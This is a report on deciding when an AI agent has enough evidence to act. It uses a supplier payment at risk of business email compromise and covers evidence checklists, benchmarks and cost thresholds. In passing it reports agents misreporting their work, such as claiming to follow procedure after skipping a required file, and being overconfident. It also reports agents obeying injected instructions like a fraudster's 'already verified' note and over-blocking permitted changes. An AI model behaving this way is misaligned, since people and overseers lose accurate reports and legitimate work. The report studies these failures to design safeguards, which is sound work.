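# Deciding when there is enough evidence to let an AI agent act

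## What is being decided, with a supplier payment as the example

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a user's goal over several steps and chooses at least some of those steps itself. Most run on a large language model and act through tools, which are functions the model can call to search a database, open a file, send an email or move money. There is no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, describes them as commonly having some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. The framework also makes a more useful distinction between an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and access rights let it do, and its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to do a task. An agent that follows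 a fixed procedure has little autonomy, but its tools and access rights may still let it transfer all the money out of a bank account.

Many tool calls only read information, but others change something outside the agent. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, call these *consequential actions*. Their examples include issuing a refund, sending a document and updating a record. Paying an invoice also qualifies. Before a consequential action runs, a person or a system has to decide whether enough is known to let it run. An accounts clerk makes this decision dozens of times a day, mostly without noticing. For an agent, the decision has to come from its instructions, the model's own judgement, a check outside the agent, or a person who signs off.

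Companies already differ on whether an agent may complete a payment itself. Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Bloomberg, October 2026) describes a pilot in which Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, have agents start and complete business invoice payments with no human authentication. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* describes an agent from Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, that does everything up to the last step. A human or a separate system must then approve the release of the money.

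### The invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle bills from its suppliers. The agent receives a $40,000 invoice from a supplier the company knows. An email, apparently from the same supplier, has asked the company to pay into a new bank account.

Businesses do change banks, so the request may be honest. Requests like it are also a common start to what the FBI calls business email compromise. *Business Email Compromise*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes criminals who break into or talk their way into email accounts and use them to divert transfers. A simpler variant needs only a fake email in the supplier's name. IC3 puts reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud among the crimes it lists. The notice, which is older, gives about $20.1 billion in exposed losses for some 158,000 US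 victims between October 2013 and December 2023, or roughly $127,000 each, so a $40,000 invoice is not an unusual target.

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They are not estimates of real fraud rates or of any company's costs.

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Amount of the invoice | $40,000 |
| Chance that the invoice is fraudulent | 2% |
| Loss if the company pays a fraudulent invoice | $40,000 (nothing recovered) |
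| Cost of holding a genuine payment | $200 |
| Cost of a call to the supplier's number on file | $15 |
| Share of genuine changes that the call passes | 95% |
| Share of fraudulent changes that the call passes | 5% |
| Cost of a review by a member of staff | $20 |

The 2% is the chance of fraud given everything the agent knows when the invoice arrives, including the change of bank details. The fraud rate among all invoices would presumably be much lower. Holding a fraudulent invoice costs nothing, but holding a genuine one costs $200, which accounts for late fees, follow-up emails and the supplier's annoyance.

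A call "passes" a change when the person who answers at the supplier confirms it. The call's reliability depends on which number the agent, or a colleague, dials. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* tells customers to use only contact details they already know and trust, because a number in the suspicious message may well belong to the fraudster. A call to a trusted number can still give the wrong result. The person who answers may not know about the new account, so a genuine change fails. A fraudulent change can pass if that person confirms it without checking, or if the fraudster replaced the number on file months earlier.

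Assuming a total loss is a pessimistic simplification. FBI IC3 urges victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately, and some of the money does come back. But recovery depends on how quickly other people act, so the assumption seems reasonable for planning.

### Permission and support

The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. *Permission* is the principal's agreement that the agent may take certain kinds of action within limits, such as paying approved suppliers up to a set amount. IMDA recommends that permissions be narrow, limited in time and no wider than the rights of the human who grants them. Some agent-payment schemes record the permission in a mandate, a signed statement of what the user approved. In the example, the agent had permission before the invoice arrived and still has it after the email.

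The agent lacks *support* for its action. An *evidence requirement* is a fact that must be established before an action, and the action has support when all of its evidence requirements have been established by the time it runs. One requirement here is that the new account belongs to the supplier. The email doesn't establish this, because a forged email would make the same claim.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the gap with a refund. A customer asks for the refund of a duplicate charge, and the agent calls the correct tool on the correct charge for the correct amount. The system reports success, but the agent never checked that the charge was a duplicate. The refund was allowed, it went through, and it may even have been due, but nothing the agent had seen by then justified it. Looking up a different charge for the same amount would not have helped, because evidence about one item does not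 carry over to another. Likewise, a call last spring that confirmed the supplier's old account is not evidence about the new one.

An agent can also have the facts right but lack permission to act. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two agents contribute to a configuration file. The finished file passes every functional test, although one contribution came from a writer whose permission had been revoked. The paper treats correctness and authority as complementary obligations, so meeting one does not satisfy the other. Similarly, if the supplier confirms the new account by phone but the finance director has meanwhile suspended the agent's right to pay, the payment must wait even though the account is genuine.

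*Authorisation* is the decision that lets one specific action run, and it needs both permission and support. Other recent preprints draw similar distinctions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the assessment of evidence from the outcome of an authorisation decision. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), which deals with agents whose access rights hide some of the relevant documents, states, "Authorization and truth are different axes." Permission can also limit support. An agent that isn't allowed to open the supplier file cannot find the number on file, however carefully it reasons about the email.

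The payments industry uses the word "authorised" differently. Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH network through which US banks exchange payments, distinguishes "unauthorized" payments from payments "authorized under False Pretenses". A payment is unauthorised if nobody with the right to approve it did so, as when a criminal takes over a company's account and sends money out. It is authorised under false pretences if the payer approved it because someone lied about who they were, whom they represented or who owned the receiving account. A fraudulent change of bank details belongs in the second category. In the terms used here, the payer gave real permission but relied on a fact that was false.

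The company could make support a condition of permission. If its grant said "pay approved suppliers, provided that the bank details are verified", the agent would have no permission to make an unsupported payment. IMDA partly takes this approach, since its examples of unauthorised actions include an agent that skips an escalation required by company policy. Wording grants this way is fine, but somebody still has to find out whether the condition holds for this invoice.

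Staff can follow a payment procedure correctly and still send the money to the wrong account. In Baltimore, according to the local news outlet The Banner, a payment the city intended for a regular contractor of its public works department went to an account in another name. The person who requested the change of account had submitted all the proper documentation, and an official said the employees who handled it broke no city policy. The receiving bank raised the alarm because the company's name did not match the account holder's. The staff had permission to pay, but the procedure they followed had not established whose account it was.

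### Four outcomes and two errors

The agent can *act* and send the $40,000 to the new account. It can *investigate further*, for example by having someone make the $15 call, and then choose among the same four options with more evidence. It can *escalate* by passing the decision to a person, whose review costs $20. Or it can *decline* and leave the invoice unpaid, which costs $200 if the invoice is genuine.

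Investigating and escalating are easy to confuse because both delay the payment. An agent that investigates gathers more evidence but still makes the decision itself. Escalating hands the decision to a reviewer, and may add no evidence if the reviewer sees only the email that the agent saw. If the reviewer calls the supplier before deciding, the payment has been both escalated and investigated.

An agent also needs to investigate before it declines to act. Lin and colleagues use the term *investigated non-action* for cases where an agent looks into the matter, finds that a necessary condition fails or remains open, and stops for that reason. On their account, an agent that is missing relevant evidence should look for it while it is still obtainable. An agent that declined the supplier's invoice as soon as it read the email would therefore have stopped too soon, even if the invoice later proved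 fraudulent. Their criterion does not account for the cost of investigating. This hardly matters when a $15 call checks a $40,000 payment, but the same call would not be worth making for a $30 invoice.

An agent can get this wrong in two opposite ways. One is a *premature action*, which is an action taken before its evidence requirements were established, whether or not it turns out well. On the assumed 2% chance of fraud, an agent that paid every such invoice at once would send the money to the right place 98 times in 100. Anyone who looked only at outcomes would think it an excellent agent for quite a while, until it lost $40,000. All 100 payments would be premature, because the agent would have the same evidence for the 98 good ones as for the two bad ones.

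The other error is withholding a justified action. An agent that declined every invoice with changed bank details would never pay a fraudster, but 98 of every 100 such invoices come from honest suppliers, who would have to wait for their money. This error attracts less attention because no single case makes the news, but it still does harm, including to the suppliers.

Making the agent more or less willing to pay reduces one error only by increasing the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both. The call in the example stops 95% of fraudulent changes while holding up only 5% of genuine ones. Neither always paying nor always refusing can achieve both.

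### Four jobs

So far the agent has appeared to decide alone. In practice the decision has parts, and different parties can hold them.

Someone has to write the evidence requirements, which state what must be established before money goes to a new account. Someone has to set the *threshold*, the minimum probability of being right needed for the payment to go ahead. The agent starts out 98% sure that the invoice is genuine. Whether 98% is enough depends on how the $40,000 compares with the $200, which is a choice about the company's money, not a fact about the invoice. Someone has to judge whether the evidence on this invoice meets the requirements and clears the threshold. And someone has to answer for the loss if the payment goes to a thief.

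In the simplest arrangement for the supplier payment, the agent does the judging and the company does everything else. Commercial products divide the work in other ways. The Paypers' *Basware launches AI agents for autonomous invoice processing* describes a system in which every agent action must pass through gates, which are checks outside the agent that can stop an action before it runs. Each customer sets its own business rules and risk thresholds, and the vendor's software enforces them. Coupa reserves the final judgement for a person or another system. In the Visa pilot, the customer tells BILL's agent what to pay and how, and the agent makes the payment.

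A business can acquire a duty to look for fraud without any change to its liability for losses. Since June 2026, Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules have required all businesses that originate ACH payments to have procedures reasonably intended to identify suspect payments. Each business chooses its own procedures, and the rules give controls on changes to vendors' payment details as an example. The rules expressly leave unchanged who bears the loss under existing law.

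Approval and accountability can be split just as sharply within a single organisation. IMDA reports that PwC Singapore uses an agentic system to draft sections of internal reports. Specialists review and approve each draft, while a separate "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the application. IMDA's general position is that organisations remain accountable for the actions of the agents they deploy, including agents supplied by an outside firm. It advises them to set out in a contract which obligations each party has.

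Whoever answers for a loss will want records, which are a different kind of evidence. Aaraj (2026), in *Technology Innovation Institute*, a commentary for Fortune, asks for evidence of what an agent did: which model ran, what data it reached, and whether the required approvals took place. Her example is a finance agent that can update vendor records and route payments. Records of the agent's actions are valuable to an auditor, but they don't show whose bank account the agent is about to pay. Everyone may have stayed within their limits, and the log may be perfect, even when the payment went to a fraudster.

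Separating the jobs helps to locate a fault. If Baltimore's employees did follow policy, the weakness lay in what the policy required them to establish, and retraining them to follow it more closely would achieve little. City officials have therefore been looking at new internal controls. An AI agent following the same rules could have made the same payment more quickly.

The division also affects what each party wants. A vendor that charges for every invoice its agent pays, and bears none of the losses from fraud, has a reason to prefer a low threshold. A clerk who would take the blame for a fraud, but gets no credit for paying promptly, has a reason to hold nearly every payment. These incentives exist even if both are careful and honest. The company in the example bears both the $40,000 and the $200, so it is the natural party to set the threshold, provided it knows roughly what the two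 errors cost.

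## Listing what must be established before the agent acts

The company in the example must decide what its agent has to be sure of before it can decide how sure the agent has to be. Its written policy may not help much. Suppose the policy reads, "Pay approved suppliers once the goods have arrived. Verify any change of bank details before paying." A clerk with ten years in the job can work from those two sentences because she already knows not to pay the same invoice twice. An agent might give the right answer if asked about double payment, but the policy doesn't require it to check whether an invoice has already been paid.

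### From a policy to a list

Requirements are easier to write for one tool call than for a whole job. "Handle supplier invoices" covers saving a new bank account, releasing a payment and emailing the supplier, and a fact that matters for one of these may be irrelevant to another. For the call that releases a payment, whoever writes the list can start with what the agent has to fill in (payee, account, amount) and write down what would make each entry correct. They can then go through the policy sentence by sentence and add the unstated facts it depends on. Finally, they can ask how the payment could go wrong even if everyone followed the policy.

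*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026), a preprint on long-running agents, gives the example of an £80 refund. The refund depends on five premises: the order arrived, it has a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 is within the current limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. In this report's terms, the last premise is permission and the other four are evidence requirements.

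Real policies produce longer lists. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) breaks down a 167-line airline policy from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. It counts 43 separate requirements, excluding sentences that only give information, such as how long a refund takes. A program could check 14 of the requirements from the proposed tool call alone, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29, such as the requirement that the customer agree to the booking, depend on the conversation or on a record the agent should have read.

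So a check given only the proposed call can settle about a third of this list. More computing power would not help, because two booking calls can be identical even though the customer confirmed only one of them, and the check would treat both the same and be wrong about one. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) collects policy violations of this kind in company workflows. An auditor given only the final action detected 9% of them, compared with 96% when it also had the accumulated state of the workflow. The 9% is low partly because the benchmark targets violations that the final action doesn't reveal, but the result still means that a list has to cover what happened before the call.

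### The definition of a supported action

Lin and colleagues' October 2026 preprint, *From Evidence to Action*, turns the idea of support into a formal test. For a consequential action *a*, Lin and colleagues write R(*a*) for the set of its evidence requirements:

Supported(*a*) ⇔ for every *r* in R(*a*), *r* is established before *a*

The arrow means "if and only if", so the action is unsupported if any item is missing, however good the evidence for the rest, and supported once every item is in place. Every item must be established before the agent acts. If the agent pays an invoice and then checks whether it was a duplicate, the payment was unsupported even if the check finds no duplicate.

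Nor does a fact count if it is true but the agent never looked it up, as with the refund of the duplicate charge. Such gaps are common. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined runs in which an agent without added checks reached the correct outcome on tasks that called for a change. In the airline tasks, 25.4% of the changes it made lacked a lookup that should have come first, and in the retail tasks 47.6% did. (The figure for telecom tasks was zero, but the paper warns that its test there was too easy to pass.)

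Many items on the list are either established or not. Others, such as whether an email is honest, can only be shown to be likely enough, and the definition does not set that threshold. It also takes the list R(*a*) as given, so an action can pass the test even when the list is bad.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence must be about the right *entity*, meaning the particular charge, customer or account that the action will affect. In the refund example from Lin and colleagues, reading $49.99 on charge C1 proves nothing about charge C2, even if the amounts match, because an agent that copied the amount from C1 would have done the same if the two charges had differed.

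An agent can also pick the wrong entity because it doesn't know a second one exists. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 older models changed that customer's account, or used its payment method, in about a quarter of conversations. Even the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth.

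Better instructions can't fix this. If every lookup returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, an agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it is equally likely in both to act before asking a question. Zhao and colleagues prove this and conclude that the tool has to change. Their best version asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With a simulated customer who knew the street, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer matched, and never touched the wrong account.

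Evidence also has to describe the *current state*. If the agent read the payment ledger last week, a colleague may since have paid an invoice it listed as unpaid. How recent the evidence must be depends on the fact. A supplier may stay on the approved list for years, but an invoice can go from unpaid to paid in a minute. When Lin and colleagues tested their scoring program, they replaced valid evidence with out-of-date evidence in 30 recorded runs and with evidence about the wrong entity in another 20, and the program rejected all 50.

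Someone must be able to trace the fact to its *source*, the lookup or message that supplied it. The agent's own assurance is not enough. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long instructions, describes a run in which Gemini 3.5 Flash asked an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The model had never opened the laboratory file it was supposed to check, but it then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure."

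A known source can still be worthless if it belongs to the person who gains from the action. Even if the email about the new bank account is fraudulent, it concerns the right supplier, it arrived today, and the agent can point to the message. The list should therefore also require the source to be *independent* of whoever would profit from a false claim, a condition that Lin and colleagues' definition does not spell out. Kang and colleagues approximate this by telling their reviewing model, a second AI model that can block the agent's actions, to trust what tools return over what customers claim. That works when the tools read the airline's own database, but an email tool returns whatever a stranger wrote.

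Evidence can lose its independence without anyone noticing. If a colleague has already copied the new account into the supplier file because of the same email, the file will match the email, but the match is no evidence that the account is genuine. Correct answers to security questions may also be weak evidence, since a fraudster who has been reading the supplier's mail can quote old invoice numbers. Zhao and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their street check, because anyone who knows the street can pass it.

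The company needs a channel that a fraudster probably doesn't control, so the call has to go to the number on file. The confirmation can't be completely independent, because the genuine supplier also gains from being paid and is the only party that knows its own bank account.

### Actions that depend on earlier actions

Many jobs consist of several consequential actions, where the result of one becomes evidence for the next. Lin and colleagues give the example of a refund that returns the identifier R42. If the agent then has to notify the customer about the refund and quote its identifier, it must use R42 as the refund tool returned it. An identifier from another refund would point the customer to the wrong transaction, and one that the agent made up from the usual pattern might not match any transaction.

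The agent has to check the result of each action against its plan, because actions can fail or do something slightly different from what the agent asked for. Some tools only acknowledge a request, so the agent has to read the record again to see whether it changed. Actions that don't depend on each other can run in any order.

In the supplier example, the agent might save the new account in the supplier file, release the payment, and then email the supplier a payment notice. Before releasing the money, the agent should read the account number back from the file, since a digit lost in saving would send $40,000 to a stranger even with no fraud. The notice should include the reference the bank returned.

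A chain of actions can also fail partway through. In one simulated run that Lin and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 changed a server setting and correctly used the resulting revision number in its next call, but entered a change-request number where the service name belonged. The system rejected the call, leaving the setting changed but no follow-up check in place. In another run, Claude submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task, but the system refused the final step, closing the filing, because Claude had not read a legal rule that the step depended on. The rule had been available from the start. Before taking the first step that is hard to undo, the agent should establish everything later steps need that doesn't depend on an earlier step's result.

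### The list for the supplier payment

The list below applies to one action, paying an invoice after a request to change bank details. It assumes the agent has permission to pay. "Lookup" means that reading a database or comparing two records gives a yes or a no.

| Requirement | Evidence that would establish it | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches exactly one approved supplier | A search of the supplier file that returns every match | Lookup |
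| The company ordered these items at this price | The purchase order | Lookup |
| The goods or services arrived | The delivery record or, for services, the manager who used them | Lookup for goods, judgement for services |
| Nobody has already paid the invoice | The payment ledger, read just before paying | Lookup |
| The invoice is not part of a larger bill split to stay under a limit | Other recent orders and invoices from the supplier | Judgement |
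| No dispute or fraud alert is open on the supplier | The register of disputes and alerts, including restricted entries | Lookup |
| The phone number on file predates the request, and someone verified its last change | The change log of the supplier file | Lookup |
| The change request is genuine | A call to that number | Judgement |
| The person who confirms the change is in a position to know | Their name and role, and what they can say about the change | Judgement |
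| The payment goes to the account that the supplier confirmed | The note of the call, compared with the saved account number | Lookup |

Ten items may be a reasonable number for one payment. In the interactive cases that Lin and colleagues built, a correct run needed an average of 5.6 to 7.1 specified lookups, depending on the type of task, and one case needed 17.

The two sentences of policy account for only some of the items in the table. Double payment, open disputes and split bills come from asking how an invoice can go wrong. Split bills are included because checking each payment separately can't catch a problem with their total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole still breaks the policy. For example, four $10,000 invoices might each be too small to need a manager's approval, even though the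 $40,000 order they belong to needs it.

Six of the items need only a lookup. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) has similar examples from airline service, such as whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation or whether an update would change the number of passengers. These checks take little compute, and there is not much reason to have a language model work out the answers. But a lookup is only as reliable as the tool it uses, and a supplier search that returned only the first match would leave the first item in the table unresolved.

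This payment is most likely to fail on the items that need judgement, and checking for paperwork does not settle them. Software can quickly check that "a member of staff has logged a call to the number on file", but the log shows only that somebody made a call, not that "the change request is genuine". The paperwork for the Baltimore payment was complete too. The logged call is worth requiring, but somebody still has to judge what the supplier said.

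### Missing items and impossible ones

A condition missing from the list goes unchecked for every payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes software that enforces written rules on agents, says that if the policy leaves out a condition, enforcement cannot recover what its author meant. The paper recommends checking a list for both *coverage*, which means that every relevant requirement in the source appears in at least one rule, and *faithfulness*, which means that every rule has a basis in the source. Neither check would have found the danger of double payment in the example, because the policy never mentions it.

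A second person who hasn't seen the list has a better chance. Lin and colleagues had two annotators reconstruct the requirements for 120 of their test cases before seeing the official ones. Across 813 requirements, raw agreement was 93% on whether each was necessary and 87% on whether the evidence had established it. The annotators belonged to the research team and the cases were artificial, so a company might see more disagreement. It would probably still find more disagreement about whether a requirement had been met than about whether it was necessary, since people can agree that the supplier must confirm a change and still argue about whether a hesitant "I think so" on the phone counts.

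Lists can also require too much. A rule to call the number on file stops every payment to a supplier that has none. Kang and colleagues found a milder case in a model-written checklist, which required customers to supply their reservation number themselves, although the airline's policy lets the agent look it up. When their reviewing model had only this checklist and had to block on any unmet item, it blocked 60.1% of attempted changes. When it could also read the original policy and treat the checklist as advice, it blocked 44.1%, and success in single runs of tasks that required a change rose from 29% to 44%. It refused the forbidden requests equally well in both versions. Because the experiment added the policy text and relaxed the blocking rule at the same time, the results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

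A single successful payment does not prove that a list is workable. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, found that editing a policy can make legitimate workflows impossible, and that neither checking individual requests nor completing one successful run reveals this. Whoever changes the list should therefore try it on a range of ordinary invoices, including awkward ones.

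Some items can be satisfied even though no lookup can settle them. Zhao and colleagues also allow an agent to act on a claim if the user answers a question about it, or if the agent tells the user of the doubt while the action can still be undone. Telling the company afterwards is a poor option for a bank transfer, because the money may be irrecoverable within hours. Asking beforehand works well if the person asked can know the answer.

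The list needs a rule for what happens when every route fails. A control layer for coding agents in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) postpones an action up to three times and tells the agent what is missing. After that, it lets the action go ahead and records the unmet conditions. This keeps a programming task from stalling forever, and a programmer can usually reverse a bad edit. The same rule would be unsafe for payments, because fraudsters would only have to wait until the attempts ran out. If an item on the supplier list is unmet, the action should be referred to a person or refused.

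### Evidence the agent may not see

Whether a requirement is met can also depend on a document the agent isn't allowed to open. The agent may read everything it can access, find nothing wrong and report that all is well. *Partial Evidence Bench* (May 2026) measures how often this happens. Its 72 tasks are split equally among reviews of business deals, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has six invented documents, one of which contains the decisive fact. The agent cannot access that document in 58 tasks but can read it in the other 14, so an agent that always says evidence is missing also does badly.

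In one task, the agent has to say whether a deal involving a company called Westbridge MedTech should proceed. The documents it can open support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex shows an uninsured liability that would make anyone who read it stop the deal. The agent gets a hint from a note in a tracking document that restricted material is excluded. The correct response is to withhold a recommendation and name what is missing.

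The benchmark's main measure is the share of incomplete tasks in which the answer looks complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. A script that answered from the visible documents and didn't mention the rest failed in this way on every incomplete task, although its average score for correct answers was between 0.58 and 0.67 out of 1. A script that reported every gap, and withheld its answer where the rules required that, never failed. Because these scripts behave in fixed ways, their scores show what the benchmark rewards but provide little evidence of how models behave.

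The results for real models are more encouraging but rest on less evidence. On the business deals, Claude Haiku gave falsely complete answers in six of the 21 incomplete tasks (28.6%) and GPT-4o in one (4.8%). Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and a small Llama model gave none, and none of the five models gave any in the compliance audits. Only the Claude models took the security tasks. They gave no falsely complete answers, but Haiku withheld its answer in 21.4% of the cases where a partial one was allowed. The models were worse at describing what was missing, with average scores between 0.35 and 0.79. The paper calls these runs preliminary, and some of the models were already old when it appeared.

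Real systems may be harder than the benchmark because they often give no hint that information is being withheld. If the legal department has restricted access to a fraud alert on the supplier, the agent's search of the register might return an empty list, just as it would if there were no alert. The agent would then tick the item because it had no sign that anything was missing. To prevent this, the search tool could report that it has withheld results, or software with full access could check the register and return only "clear" or "refer to a person". A notice of withheld results or a referral would reveal that there may be an alert. The legal department may not like that, but it reveals less than the alert itself would.

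### Cases that nobody foresaw

One could object that no list can anticipate everything. For example, a supplier may go bankrupt and its administrator may demand payment into a new account, or two suppliers may merge. One might argue that the main reason to use a language model is that it can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for.

The usual reply is that unlisted cases can go to a person by default. This works well when the *type of action* is unlisted, because software can detect that a tool call has no list attached. *Never the Number* (2026), a preprint on systems whose outputs people take as fact, adds that a system should refuse an unsupported request rather than turn it into a similar action. Without that rule, an agent with no list for deposits might enter a deposit as an invoice, and the entry would pass the invoice checks.

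The reply is weaker when the action is on the list and only the circumstances are new. The administrator's request could satisfy nearly every item in the table, and it would go to review only if somebody noticed that it was odd. The company can reduce the problem by stating what the list covers, for example invoices from existing suppliers that are still trading, and sending everything else to review. It can also let the agent escalate for reasons not on the list, as long as the agent cannot use its own reasons to skip an item. Some strange cases will still get through, but they would also get through without a list, as would many ordinary cases that the list would have caught.

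Review by default costs money. At $20 a review, checking a $40,000 invoice is worth paying for, but if a third of all the company's invoices fell outside the list, the agent would send a clerk so much work that it would hardly be worth using.

### Who should write the list

The company should write the list because it bears the loss, but no single employee knows enough to do it alone. Accounts staff know how invoices go wrong. The people who maintain the tools know what a search leaves out, which can be hard to tell from the results. Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the non-benchmark tools that cap their number of results, about two in five gave no sign that more records existed.

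A language model can write a useful first draft of the checklist. Kang and colleagues had a model write theirs and used a further model pass to look for errors, then compared the result by hand with the airline's policy. Of the 43 requirements, the checklist stated 34 exactly, covered 8 in part and missed one, the rule that cabin class can't change once any flight in the booking has been flown. Two of its 48 items had no basis in the policy. It also listed three free bags for some passengers who are allowed four. This is a good draft for a few minutes of machine time, but its mistakes would be enforced along with the rest if nobody corrected them first.

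A model's review missed the errors, and Kang and colleagues note that agreement between two models is not independent validation. Some systems still use no human reviewer. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), one model drafts rules from an agent's instructions, and an automatic checker and a second model send drafts back until they meet a set standard. By contrast, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) keeps the model's output as a draft until a person has accepted or corrected it. Each rule carries the identifier of its source sentence, so the reviewer can easily compare the two. Human review seems well worth an afternoon for rules that control when $40,000 leaves the company.

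Approval matters more when the agent that will make the payments also drafts the list, because the list limits what that agent may do. If the agent omits an item, it no longer has to check that item. The company should approve the list once and keep it fixed, because the same model may produce a different list next time. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) warns that repeated runs on the same policy text can extract different rules.

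An agent that wrote a new list for every invoice would run a worse risk, because it would decide what to check after reading the suspicious email. *HANDBOOK.md* reports that one common failure is for an agent to follow an official-sounding instruction it finds during its work instead of the policy it was given. A fraudster who writes "our bank has already verified this account" could therefore influence which checks the agent puts on its list.

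## How sure to be before acting

Once the list is complete, the company knows what its agent must establish, but not how sure the agent must be. Searching the ledger can settle whether anyone has already paid the invoice, but a phone call can't make it completely certain that the change of bank details is genuine, so the company has to accept some risk. How much risk to accept depends on what a mistake would cost and what else the agent could do with the invoice.

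### The threshold follows from the costs

Let q be the chance that the invoice is fraudulent, given all the evidence so far, and p = 1 − q the chance that it is genuine. If the agent pays, the company loses $40,000 when the invoice is fraudulent and nothing when it is genuine, so the expected cost is 40,000q. If the agent holds the payment, the company loses $200 when the invoice is genuine, so the expected cost is 200(1 − q). Paying is cheaper when

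40,000q < 200(1 − q), or q < 200/40,200 ≈ 0.5%

The agent should therefore be about 99.5% sure that the invoice is genuine before it pays. It starts out 98% sure, when paying would cost an average of $800 and holding would cost an average of $196, so it should hold.

The answer changes if a member of staff can review the invoice for $20. We assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The review costs $20 whether or not the invoice is genuine, so paying without one is cheaper only when the expected loss from fraud, 40,000q, is less than $20. This requires p to exceed 1 − 20/40,000, or 99.95%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the general rule: act if the probability of being right is above 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). They prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's probabilities are accurate. At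 the invoice threshold, the chance of fraud is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and reviewing 2,000 invoices costs $40,000, the same as one fraud.

| Chance of fraud | Expected cost of paying | Of holding | Of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $38,000 | $10 | $20 | Hold |
| 2% | $800 | $196 | $20 | Review |
| 0.1% | $40 | about $200 | $20 | Review |
| 0.03% | $12 | about $200 | $20 | Pay |

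When the chance of fraud is 0.1%, the agent should pay if its only other option is to hold the payment, but it should ask for a review if it can. Because the right choice changes even though the evidence and the amount stay the same, a rule such as "pay when 99.5% sure" is incomplete unless it states the agent's other options. If a cheap and reliable review is available, the agent should hold the payment without one only when the chance of fraud is above 90%.

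Reviewers make mistakes, but this has little effect on the threshold. If a reviewer missed one fraud in five, the threshold would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.06%, although the company would still lose $40,000 on each missed fraud.

### What to count as the cost of an error

The example assumes that the company never gets its money back. If banks returned half of it on average, the loss would be $20,000 and both cut-offs would roughly double, to a 1% chance of fraud when the alternative is holding and 0.1% when it is review. That average has to include cases where nobody noticed the fraud until the money was gone.

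A reversible mistake costs less only if someone notices it in time, so reversibility alone doesn't justify a loose threshold. Suppose the agent is about to save the new account in the supplier file, and that a colleague would catch a wrong entry 95 times in 100 before any money moves and correct it for $10. In the other five cases, the company would pay $40,000 to a thief. A wrong entry then costs about $2,010 on average (0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $40,000), nearly all of it from the five cases that nobody catches. If a review costs $20, the agent should save the entry without one only if the chance that it is wrong is below about 1%.

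Small actions cause a different problem. A $20 review of a $40 refund is worth paying for only if the refund is more likely than not to be wrong. This rule is sensible for one refund, but a customer who discovers it can keep claiming, and a thousand refunds could cost the company $40,000. Splitting a bill has a similar effect. Suppose four $10,000 invoices all name the same new account. If the agent considers each invoice alone, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 0.2%. But one fraudster would collect all four payments, and a single review could settle them together. The agent should therefore add up all the payments that depend on the same fact before comparing costs.

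*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running ledger of the harm an agent has done across its tool calls and uses past runs to decide when to stop it. The paper also tests showing the scoring model only the records that link private data to an outgoing action. In replayed runs, this roughly halved the number of records the model had to read and let agents finish more tasks, but a random selection of the same size worked about as well. For refunds, the ledger seems more useful than filtering the records.

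Comparing expected costs also works only if the company can absorb a bad year. A small firm that would go bankrupt after losing $40,000 should count that loss as more than $40,000.

### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

An agent could state how sure it is, and the company could compare the answer with 99.95%. This works only if the agent is *well calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent rates many payments as 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 of them are safe.

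Agents tend to overestimate how well they have done. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared the success rates agents estimated after finishing tasks with their actual success rates. In the worst case, Gemini predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best calibration, but they remained overconfident. Gathering evidence does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools systematically made agents overconfident, which the paper attributes to noisy search results. This is a problem for the supplier payment, since the agent is supposed to become sure by looking things up.

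Even a small bias matters near 100%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the agent overstated its probability by half a percentage point, it would skip the review whenever its true probability was above 99.45%. At 99.45%, paying without a review has an expected loss of $220, which a $20 review would have prevented. An agent that understated its probability by half a point would never be sure enough to pay without a review, but would waste at most $20 on each invoice. The company should therefore worry much more about overconfidence.

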